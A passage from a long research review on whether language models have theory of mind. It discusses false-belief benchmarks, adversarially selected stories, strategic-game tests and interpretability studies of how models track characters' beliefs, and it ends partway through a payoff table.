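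| Mark moves the cat from a glass chest to a clear plastic box | Box | Chest (94%) |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | Box | Basket (97%) |

Some of these results are ambiguous. The story with the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room, so a reader might discount the call. The wording of the question also mattered. When GPT-3.5 had to complete "Mark will look for the cat in the", it gave "basket" a probability of 54 per cent and "box" 43 per cent.

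Ullman also rejected Kosinski's choice between the two conclusions. A test can be valid for children and not for machines, because we judge minds partly by what produces the behaviour. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not a recording that does. Children have also encountered far less language than a model, and we have other reasons to think they understand people.

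### How people do on the same tests

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to GPT and LLaMA2 models and to 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas stories, in which a speaker offends someone without realising it. LLaMA2 seemed to do better than people on these stories.

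Follow-up tests changed the interpretation of GPT-4's and LLaMA2's scores on the faux pas test. GPT-4's errors came from extreme caution about committing to a conclusion, so its low score was a surface failure. LLaMA2's correct answers may have come only from a bias towards saying that people don't know things, which is the right answer whenever someone has made a faux pas.

Hu and colleagues report that people in Strachan's study also did worse on altered stories, although the models did much worse still. Ullman, one of Hu's coauthors, had assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. People have theory of mind, so their errors show that the alterations add some other difficulty. Only the models' additional errors could be evidence of a deficit in theory of mind.

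Turning a scene into text may add to the difficulty. Psychologists usually act out these stories for children with dolls or puppets, and a child can ignore whatever doesn't matter. But readers may take any detail as a hint, like the remark about the small kiwis. Hu and colleagues imagine a version of the transparent-bag story which adds that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents. Although this is obvious, a reader may infer from its mention that Sam has to rely on the label. The sentence "Sam reads the label" could have a similar effect. A model might therefore give the wrong answer partly because it has learned what writers usually imply.

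### Stories selected because a model fails them

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that builds stories from simple actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. Characters can also watch in secret or miss an event because they are distracted. The program updates what each character knows after every action, so it can compute the answers to its own questions. The researchers checked 100 of these answers and agreed with 99.

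The program then searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It questions the model about many partial stories and gives priority to extending those the model answers least accurately. On the hardest sets of stories, GPT-4o answered 9 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none.

These figures are the lowest results from 18 sets of stories, so they do not measure how often the models fail in general. GPT-4o scored 77 per cent on its easiest set. It scored 61 per cent on a random sample of 1,000 questions from all the stories selected to fool it. This sample also included harder questions about what one character thinks another believes.

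Selecting stories that fool a model can make it look worse even if no story is especially hard for it. Suppose every story has five questions and a model has an independent 80 per cent chance of answering each one correctly. It will get at most two right in about 6 per cent of stories, so a search through 50 stories will find about three on which it scores 40 per cent or less by chance. GPT-4o did better on stories selected to fool other models than on those selected to fool it, scoring 68 per cent on Llama's and 74 per cent on those of Mixtral, another open model. Some of its difficulty was therefore specific to the stories selected for it.

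The search is still useful, because a reliable method should work even when someone deliberately looks for exceptions. The errors show that GPT-4o did not have one, at least without more reasoning or better prompts. But much of the problem was losing track of events, which would cause errors even in a story without characters, so the errors do not show that the model had trouble with beliefs in particular. About half the questions had the same answer whichever character they concerned, so the model only had to keep track of events to answer them. GPT-4o got 37 per cent of these right, compared with 58 per cent of the questions on which characters' beliefs could differ. Llama's scores were 31 and 49 per cent.

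Sclar and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on nearly 80,000 examples from ExploreToM. Its accuracy rose from 68 to 95 per cent on ToMi, an older test that uses some of the same actions, but stayed below 1 per cent on FANToM, which tests beliefs in long conversations. The model may have learned to handle one type of story rather than reason about beliefs in general. The conversations were much longer than the training stories, so length could also explain the failure.

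### Reasoning models and new versions of Ullman's stories

Newer models' training data may include Ullman's stories, so De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones based on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. In one, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. He should still believe that the box contains toys.

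They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, the last both with and without thinking. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned full marks. An answer earned half marks if the reasoning came close or the model later corrected itself. All five did perfectly on the simplest classic false-belief stories. The new stories were harder, and two types defeated nearly every model. Adding up the published scores gives these totals:

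| Model | Five types of story (out of 10) | The two hardest types (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with thinking | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude without thinking | 7 | 0 |

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models more robust but does not give them a new way of reasoning about minds. The comparison between the two versions of Claude offers some support for the claim about robustness, since thinking raised the score on six questions and lowered it on none. But each gain was only half a mark, and the six questions came from four stories.

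One of Claude's corrections suggests that it could already infer what Jake believed. Answering without thinking, it first said Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box himself. The follow-up question gave Claude room to write more and perhaps a hint that its first answer was wrong, but no new facts about Jake.

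The second part of the conclusion relies mainly on Yue and colleagues' pass@k study, which was not about theory of mind. De Haan and colleagues did not compare any reasoning model with its base model or measure pass@k, and they recommend that future studies do so. Their results are compatible with their conclusion but would look much the same if training had added new abilities.

They also cite results from other benchmarks, which complicate the claim about robustness. One benchmark includes true-belief stories, in which a character's belief is correct. A model that always assumes characters have missed something would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini moved in this direction as its reasoning effort increased:

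| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini scored nearly perfectly on false beliefs, but its average did not improve. This resembles the shifting thresholds in the logic tests. More reasoning did improve o1's average, but a test with only false-belief stories would have missed that improvement and greatly exaggerated o3-mini's.

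### A flower in plain view

The models failed two types of problem. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase and goes out. Adu then comes back, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view there. The other type uses transparent containers.

In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. This suggests that Claude recognised the familiar plot and missed the change. De Haan and colleagues think that models fail because solving the task requires picturing the scene.

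But the story itself may be flawed. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room when he returns. The new version leaves this out and, even after Adu enters, still describes him as not knowing what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably take the question to mean where Adu will look first. De Haan and colleagues report no human scores for these stories, so we do not know how many people would choose the suitcase.

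Researchers could apply the method that Pi and colleagues used on the transparent container, first adding a sentence saying that Adu looks around, and then one saying that he recognises the flower on the suitcase. If the first sentence corrected the answer, the original story was probably unclear. If only the second did, the models would seem to miss the step from seeing to recognising, as GPT-4 did. If neither helped, a reasoning deficit would be more likely.

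De Haan and colleagues also wrote a new version of the story about Mark but did not report results for it. This is unfortunate, because the person who moves the object knows where it is, regardless of what he can see when he comes back.

### Matching people's answers or their methods

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having theory of mind". It can mean that a model gives the same answers as people about what others think, or that it also reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. Kosinski's results concern the answers, while Ullman used altered stories to look for differences in computation, so they could both be right.

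Hu and colleagues use the example of a robot in front of a mirror to show why answers alone are not enough. Psychologists put a red dot on a child's forehead and see whether she touches it when she looks in the mirror. If she does, this suggests that she recognises herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be informative about children.

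Hu and colleagues think tests should focus on the computation, but Millière and Rathkopf would also count a system as competent if it tracked beliefs reliably in some other way. It is more useful to test whether a model's method works in new situations, as some of the tests Hu and colleagues recommend do. In one, a model learns that a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of going round a pit, and then has to apply this to a character who can go through a hole in a barrier.

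Such generalisation is hard to judge when the stories are familiar. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that GPT-4's training data probably included many published theory-of-mind tests. Developers can also train a model on the exact stories it failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" the test. The model then seems to improve even if its method stays the same. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models, whose weights outsiders can keep fixed.

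Even with a new story, a model can give the right answer without tracking what the characters believe. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend ruling out such associations one by one, as researchers who study animals do, and combining several kinds of evidence.

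Another approach is to ask the model for more than a final answer. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list the beliefs of every character in a story. A model might correctly say that Bob will look for a ball in the box, yet wrongly claim that Bob thinks Alice knows it has moved. The best model reached an F1 score of 61.63 per cent, which combines the share of its listed beliefs that were correct with the share of correct beliefs that it listed. Models had particular trouble working out which characters had access to which facts.

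However, that score is weak evidence of a deficit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists for the 895 stories, after the researchers compared its output with human annotations on 21 other stories. A story supports many trivial beliefs, so a model may lose marks for disagreeing with Claude about which ones are worth listing.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Story-based tests usually measure whether a model can say what someone believes or will do, but using that information to decide how to act is a further step. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to turn them into actions. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap".

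Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them. They measure the second by regret, the reward a player loses by not making the best response:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the player's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best response.

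In one test, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The winning move earns 1 point every round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret, or shortfall from the best possible score, of 1 point per round. Llama-2-70B predicted its partner's moves with 96.8 per cent accuracy, but its regret was 0.97, nearly as bad as random play. If it had made the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

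The gap is real, but it probably does not concern theory of mind. After a long run of "rock", predicting another "rock" only requires continuing a pattern, which is what language models learn to do. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3-70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned from experience. The model had nothing left to infer about its partner, so the remaining errors must have another cause. The researchers suspect that the model has difficulty reasoning over long prompts.

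A reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite gap. It predicted just 64 per cent of fixed partners' moves, but its regret against them was only 0.07. With partners that responded to its moves, its regret varied widely between games and was 0.91 in rock, paper, scissors and 0.05 in a coordination game.

More recent results are better. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested models and people in two games. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that predicted how its choices would influence the player. GPT-5's score as the employee did not differ significantly from that of 67 people. In the other game, a version of rock, paper, scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and beat the human average.

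This is evidence against a general inability to adapt to others. But the people had at most three seconds for each move in the second game, while GPT-5 could reason at length, so the comparison does not show that GPT-5 is more competent.

Sohail and colleagues also had weaker models predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4. Its predictions were wrong more often than chance, so the improvement cannot have come from understanding the employer correctly. Players who changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped by making Gemini less repetitive.

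### Knowing what one does not know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) separates stating a belief from acting on it, and tests whether models recognise their own ignorance. The model plays a game with a teammate against two opponents. It reads about people who enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. It then learns that one player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that, the model can ask someone what is in the container or tell someone, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing any.

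If the model's character sees an apple put in a box and then leaves while the others stay, someone may move the apple, so Ackerman counts asking the teammate as correct. If the character stays and sees everything, the correct action is to pass. A model that always chooses the same action scores 50 per cent.

Ackerman tested 28 models. Without any written reasoning, several of the more capable ones did well only when they had to judge a teammate's knowledge:

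| Without thinking | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | Teammate's true or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 91.7% | 56.7% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 77.0% |

Ackerman describes this as a selective deficit in modelling oneself. The label fits GPT-5.2-chat well, but the other three models also had trouble elsewhere. A common error was to tell a teammate something the teammate already correctly believed.

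The ten human participants did well on all the tasks, which shows that the game is clear enough to play. They may not be typical, because Ackerman recruited them through online groups for AI alignment.

In the first of two controls that help locate the failure, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The average score of seven capable models on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2 to 91.9 per cent, so these models could usually choose the right action once they had this information. Seven weaker models hardly improved, so they had a separate problem turning knowledge into action.

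In the second control, the models read the original stories but answered questions instead of choosing actions. Six models correctly stated the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7 per cent of the time. When asked whether they themselves knew for certain what was in the container, they averaged 61.5 per cent. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 52.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.5 per cent on this question but 50 per cent when it had to act, so failing to recognise its ignorance does not fully explain its failure to act.

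Ackerman asked the question behind the near-perfect false-belief score only about stories in which the teammate was wrong, but many of the mistakes in the game involved teammates who were right. The two results therefore do not show how often a model stated a belief correctly and then ignored it in the same situation.

The self-knowledge task has its own problem, because even a player who perfectly understands her own ignorance should pass if she thinks the apple is probably still in the box. Asking loses half a point and secures an answer worth 1 point, for a net gain of 0.5. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the apple is still in the box, passing and answering "apple" gains 0.7 on average. The direct question about certainty is better evidence because it involves no points.

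The comparison between self and teammate also changes two things at once. When a teammate is ignorant, the model has read that someone changed the contents after the teammate left, but when the model's own character is ignorant, the story mentions no change and the model has to realise that one could have happened unseen. A fairer comparison would have the teammate and the model's character both leave, so that neither can know what happened next. If models then misjudged the teammate as well, their difficulty would be with unmentioned events rather than with judging what their own character knows.

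Written reasoning removed much of the problem. With it, the best models reached human level on self-knowledge and nearly perfect scores on the other tasks. In the apple example, GPT-5 chose to pass when it answered at once, but asked its teammate when it could reason first.

Evidence also suggests that some models track beliefs without writing anything out first. When Ackerman added more events to the stories, models that had succeeded at judging others' beliefs stayed about as accurate as before, but their accuracy fell when the added events changed what characters knew or believed. There is no obvious reason why a model that relied only on familiar wording would show this pattern.

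### Which failures look like deficits

The strongest candidate for a real deficit is the failure of GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6, when answering without written reasoning, to recognise that they might not know something. They failed both in their actions and in their answers to a direct question, although they were told in the game's rules that players do not learn what happens in a room they have left. Written reasoning corrects such failures in the best models, so any deficit applies only when models answer without it. The deficit may not exist in the strongest models of December 2026, which Ackerman did not test.

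Even this could be a surface failure. Scores so close to 50 per cent suggest that the models nearly always gave the same answer, as Qwen3-0.6B did when it answered YES to every logic question. Researchers could check whether the margin between "yes" and "no" is higher when the character knows what is in the container. If it is, the models distinguish the two cases but apply the wrong threshold.

GPT-4o's errors on ExploreToM's stories also look like a deficit, but mainly in keeping track of events. Without human scores on the flower stories, we can't say that the models' answers were wrong, let alone that they show a deficit.

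## How models track beliefs internally, and whether they act on them

When a model answers wrongly about what a character thinks, its hidden states may show whether it had worked out the belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looked for such evidence in Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". The researchers trained linear probes on the output of each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

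Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but probes on some heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads along the direction for statements that a character believes although they are false. They did the same with DeepSeek-7B, another small model:

| | True-belief version right | False-belief version right | Both versions right |
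|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering helped Mistral answer the two versions differently, as the task requires. DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but it got both versions right hardly more often than before. The share of stories for which it got exactly one version right rose from 46 to 61 per cent. We would expect this if steering mostly pushed DeepSeek towards treating characters as mistaken, whether or not they had seen the change.

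*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes for a character's belief reached about 80 per cent accuracy in Llama-2-13B and 60 per cent in Pythia-12B. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the probes had not simply memorised their training examples.

The researchers also changed the prompts in four ways. Probes for the character's belief became less accurate when the prompt included ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. Accuracy also generally fell when the prompt specified that the statement being tested referred to the end of the story, which the researchers had expected to help. Only stating the character's initial belief improved accuracy. Probes for whether the tested statement was true stayed accurate throughout,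 at about 95 per cent even with the irrelevant statement added. Bortoletto and colleagues concluded that the models' representations of facts were robust but their representations of other people's beliefs were brittle.

The comparison may be unfair to beliefs, because the facts were much easier for the probes to detect. Even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters reached 95 per cent on the facts, and the probes succeeded from the first layers. In Noor's story, the true statement names the milk that arrives last, so a probe could identify it by matching a few words.

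Steering worked better for Llama-2-13B-chat than for DeepSeek. It raised the share of stories for which Llama got both versions right from 47 to 91 per cent. A general push towards "she is mistaken" could not have produced that increase.

### The lookback mechanism

Probes can find a belief without revealing how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models get from a story to an answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, such as what Carla believes is in the cup, or answer "unknown" if the character cannot know.

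According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in five steps:

1. **Ordering labels.** As it reads the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. **Binding.** The model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". There they form an address, "second character, second container". The same hidden state also holds coffee's own label, "second drink".
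3. **Pointer.** When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. This copy is the pointer.
4. **First lookback.** Attention heads at the last token find the address that matches the pointer. They retrieve the label "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
5. **Second lookback.** The retrieved label now acts as a pointer itself. Attention heads use it to find the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

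Similarly, a library reader gets a book's shelf mark from the catalogue and uses it to find the book. This method suits a language model because the story comes before the question, so the model can label everything once and then look up only what the question requires.

The matching in steps 4 and 5 uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. A head computes a vector q, the query, at the last token and a vector kᵢ, the key, at each earlier token i. Apart from a scaling factor, it gives token i the weight

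wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens it can attend to. If the pointer's product with the address at "coffee" is 6 and its product with the address at "beer" is 1, "coffee" gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight. The head therefore retrieves almost entirely what "coffee" holds.

### A patch that produces a third answer

The best evidence for these steps comes from patching between two stories. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time.

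Patching after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved its answer and the patch copied that word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer" instead.

Neither run had produced "beer", and the word does not appear in the tea story, so the patch cannot have carried it over. The lookback mechanism predicts "beer" because, at these layers, the last token holds the label "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer. The researchers predicted this specific third answer, whereas most patching experiments only show that copying a state from a successful run makes the answer more like that run's answer, which could happen for many reasons.

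The patch might still have worked only by suppressing "coffee", which could leave "beer" as the leading candidate because each story contains only two drinks. A story with three or more drinks would be a stricter test, because the label would have to select one particular drink from those remaining.

Two further experiments make mere suppression less likely. In the first, the researchers swapped the addresses at the two drinks without changing the question. Between layers 33 and 38, this sent the lookback to the wrong drink and changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". In the second, they swapped the labels at the characters and containers. When the change spread through the model, the pointer and addresses changed together and still matched, so the answer should stay the same. When the researchers froze the hidden states of the drinks, only the pointer changed, and the answer became "beer".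 The answer therefore depends on whether the pointer and address match, as the mechanism requires.

### When one character can see the other

If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should answer "coffee" instead of "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues found an extra lookback for this case. The model creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of the label to look back at that sentence. The information they retrieve adds Carla's knowledge to Bob's. This information is probably Carla's ordering label, but the researchers could not establish this with only two characters.

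To test the idea, the researchers took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and patched in hidden states from one in which he can. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink between layers 10 and 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. This pattern fits a lookback well, because between layers 24 and 31 one patch changes only the address and the other only the pointer.

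However, each container in these stories is filled only once, so no character's belief goes out of date. A character either knows the contents or does not, so the main experiments concern knowledge and ignorance rather than the false beliefs of the Maxi story. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to the set of stories that includes Noor's, where beliefs can be false.

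### One mechanism for beliefs, photographs and code

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied outdated beliefs, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice would look for it on Elm Avenue, unless she saw Bob move it.

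A photograph or a Python variable can go out of date in the same way. A picture of the truck taken before Bob moves it still shows Elm Avenue afterward. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, but after `b = a`, `b` changes too because both names refer to the same list.

Sahin and colleagues built pairs of stories that differ in whether the belief is out of date, in the right answer, or in both:

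| What differs | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the belief is out of date | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Elm) |
| The answer | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice misses a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Juniper) |
| Both | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Juniper) |

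They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one story into the other and measured the change in the margin between the two streets. In the first pair, a patch can again produce an answer that neither run gave. The answer to both stories is "Elm", but patching a head that carries the signal "out of date" should shift the second story's answer towards Juniper, the truck's original location.

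The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35, while those that mattered when only the answer changed were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The earlier group signals whether Alice's belief is out of date, and the later group retrieves the street. Across all 1,920 heads, the two patterns of effects had a correlation of only 0.21.

When both properties changed, the pattern was almost exactly the sum of the other two, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma-2-27B gave nearly the same result. This suggests that the model needs no third group of heads to combine the two steps. But the researchers patched each head separately, so the sum doesn't show what happens when both groups change at once. A correlation also ignores overall size, so it would still be 0.98 if every combined effect were half as large.

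Further tests connected the two groups. The researchers subtracted the average difference between hidden states for outdated and current beliefs just before the later heads. In stories where Alice's belief was out of date, those heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding the difference in stories where her belief was current had the opposite effect. Transferring only the changed queries to an otherwise normal run moved the answer in the same direction, but less far. The signal therefore works partly by changing where the later heads attend.

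Mostly the same early heads responded to outdated beliefs, photographs and variables. To test whether they also used the same signal, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of them with directions taken from each kind of problem. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the problem's own direction:

| Source of the direction | Belief stories | Photograph stories | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|
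| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the 20.9 from belief directions. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect. Memorised stories about characters who miss a change can't easily explain why directions from code and photographs also work. But the tasks share these directions unevenly, since Python directions had little effect on answers about photographs.

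Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a similar division in three families of open models. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model should answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. The researchers found a small part of the hidden state that controls the colour in the answer. They trained a set of directions to change answers about belief, and the same directions changed answers about reality nearly as well, so this part does not determine whether the model reports the belief or the reality.

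The model makes that choice at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took another part of the hidden state from a different context, where someone had a belief about an object of a third colour, and inserted it into a question about the real cup. The answer always changed to Anna's "blue" and never to the third colour. Removing this part from OLMo-2-7B during normal operation lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

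The colour words also show why a successful probe can mislead. In one Qwen model, a probe on these words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the part that controlled the colour worked the same way for both clauses, and the separation that affects the answer happens later.

### Does a general mechanism count as theory of mind?

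On one view, a system that treats Alice's belief like an old photograph may only be comparing a record with the present, without representing a mind. Unlike photographs, beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, change when someone lies, and can be about other beliefs. In people, according to research that Sahin and colleagues review, a region near the back of the right side of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to equally outdated photographs, although some researchers dispute what this means. The experiments found no comparable specialisation in the models.

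The other answer is that the ability counts as theory of mind regardless of the mechanism behind it. The definition of theory of mind does not require parts dedicated to it. People recognise letters with the same eyes they use for faces, and we still say they can read. Rejecting the models' method because people may use a different one would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

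Both answers tend to leave out the inference that comes before the signal. To determine whether Alice's belief is out of date, the model must infer from the story that she did not see the truck move. For a photograph it has to compare times, and for Python it has to account for what `copy()` does. The shared heads receive the results of these different inferences. Processing specific to minds could therefore happen earlier in the model, and Sahin and colleagues accept that their experiments do not rule this out.

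For simple stories like these, the second answer seems better. A model that reliably uses what Alice saw to predict where she will look has part of the ability, however it stores the result. This doesn't show that the model can handle lies, desires or beliefs about beliefs.

The shared mechanism also helps diagnose failures. If a model fails a belief story but solves a photograph version with the same events, it probably has trouble working out what the character saw or knew. If it fails both, it more likely has trouble keeping track of events, as GPT-4o seemed to on ExploreToM's stories.

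### The stories that models fail

The main limitation of this research is that it explains successes. Prakash and colleagues ran their experiments on 80 samples that the model answered correctly. Steele and colleagues used only models large enough to solve their task. Sahin and colleagues used simple variants of the classic story and did not test the attention heads they studied on the more complex stories from ExploreToM. In those stories, a character may see an object move and later hear, wrongly, that it is back in its old place.

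In those stories, the mechanism may break down, it may work correctly but receive wrong information, or the model may use a less reliable one instead. If the model correctly registers that a character's belief is out of date but then retrieves the wrong location, it has made the inference about the character's mind and failed at a later step. If it never registers this, it may be missing the inference itself.

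To distinguish them, researchers could collect complex stories that an open model fails and pair each with a simpler one that it solves. They would first check whether the signal from the early heads is correct in the failed story. If it is, they could repair only the later heads' queries and see whether those heads then find the right location. If the signal is wrong, they could insert the correct one from the solved story. The two stories should use different locations so that the patch cannot carry over the solved story's answer.

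If repairing the queries corrected the model's answer, that would suggest a surface failure, provided the same repair does not spoil correct answers. Repairing the signal would supply the conclusion that the character's belief is out of date, so success there would instead show that the fault lies earlier and the rest of the mechanism still works. If neither repair helped, the model might be using another mechanism.

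The stories should contain at least three locations to rule out a simple switch between two. Photograph versions with the same number of events would show whether the fault is specific to beliefs.

### From beliefs to moves in strategic games

In Riemer and colleagues' games of rock, paper, scissors, models often predicted their partner's move but failed to choose the move that would beat it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines models' internals to separate errors in forming a belief from failures to act on it.

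Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B played three kinds of game. In the first, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The second is a form of poker with three players and 20 cards, in which each player sees only one card. In the third, The Chameleon, players give one-word clues about a secret word and try to identify the one player who does not know it.

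Sobotka and colleagues used linear probes to predict the hidden facts, such as the opponent's probability of playing A, from the model's activations just before it chose its move. They call these estimates "internal beliefs". They also asked the model for the same information in words, and the probes were more accurate than its answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use an untrained readout.

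The probes had an advantage, because they learned from many finished games and the model received no such training. A probe might also do the inference itself, so the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the information stated in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe at inferring the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting past moves. On harder questions, such as which of two types of opponent the model faced, it performed near chance, so the model must have done some of the inference for those questions.

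### Errors in forming beliefs

The internal estimates became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences. When two types of opponent differed only in how often they played A, the probes identified the right type more than 75 per cent of the time in the larger models. When the opponent's habits also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65 per cent. When the model first had to work out each type's best strategy from a table of points, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

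The models also became worse at learning from new evidence. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28 per cent of the time and the other 63 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the change in the logarithm of the odds after the opponent plays A should be

ln(0.28 / 0.63) ≈ −0.81.

If both types were equally likely before, the chance of facing the first type should fall from 50 to about 31 per cent. Sobotka and colleagues compared correct updates like this one with the changes in Llama's internal estimates. Llama's updates were about the right size early in the game, but it increasingly underreacted to its opponent's moves. By round 10, the correlation between its updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value.

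### Failures to act on beliefs

To measure the second kind of error, the researchers compared a model's play with the best response to its internal estimate, which is the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Model's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

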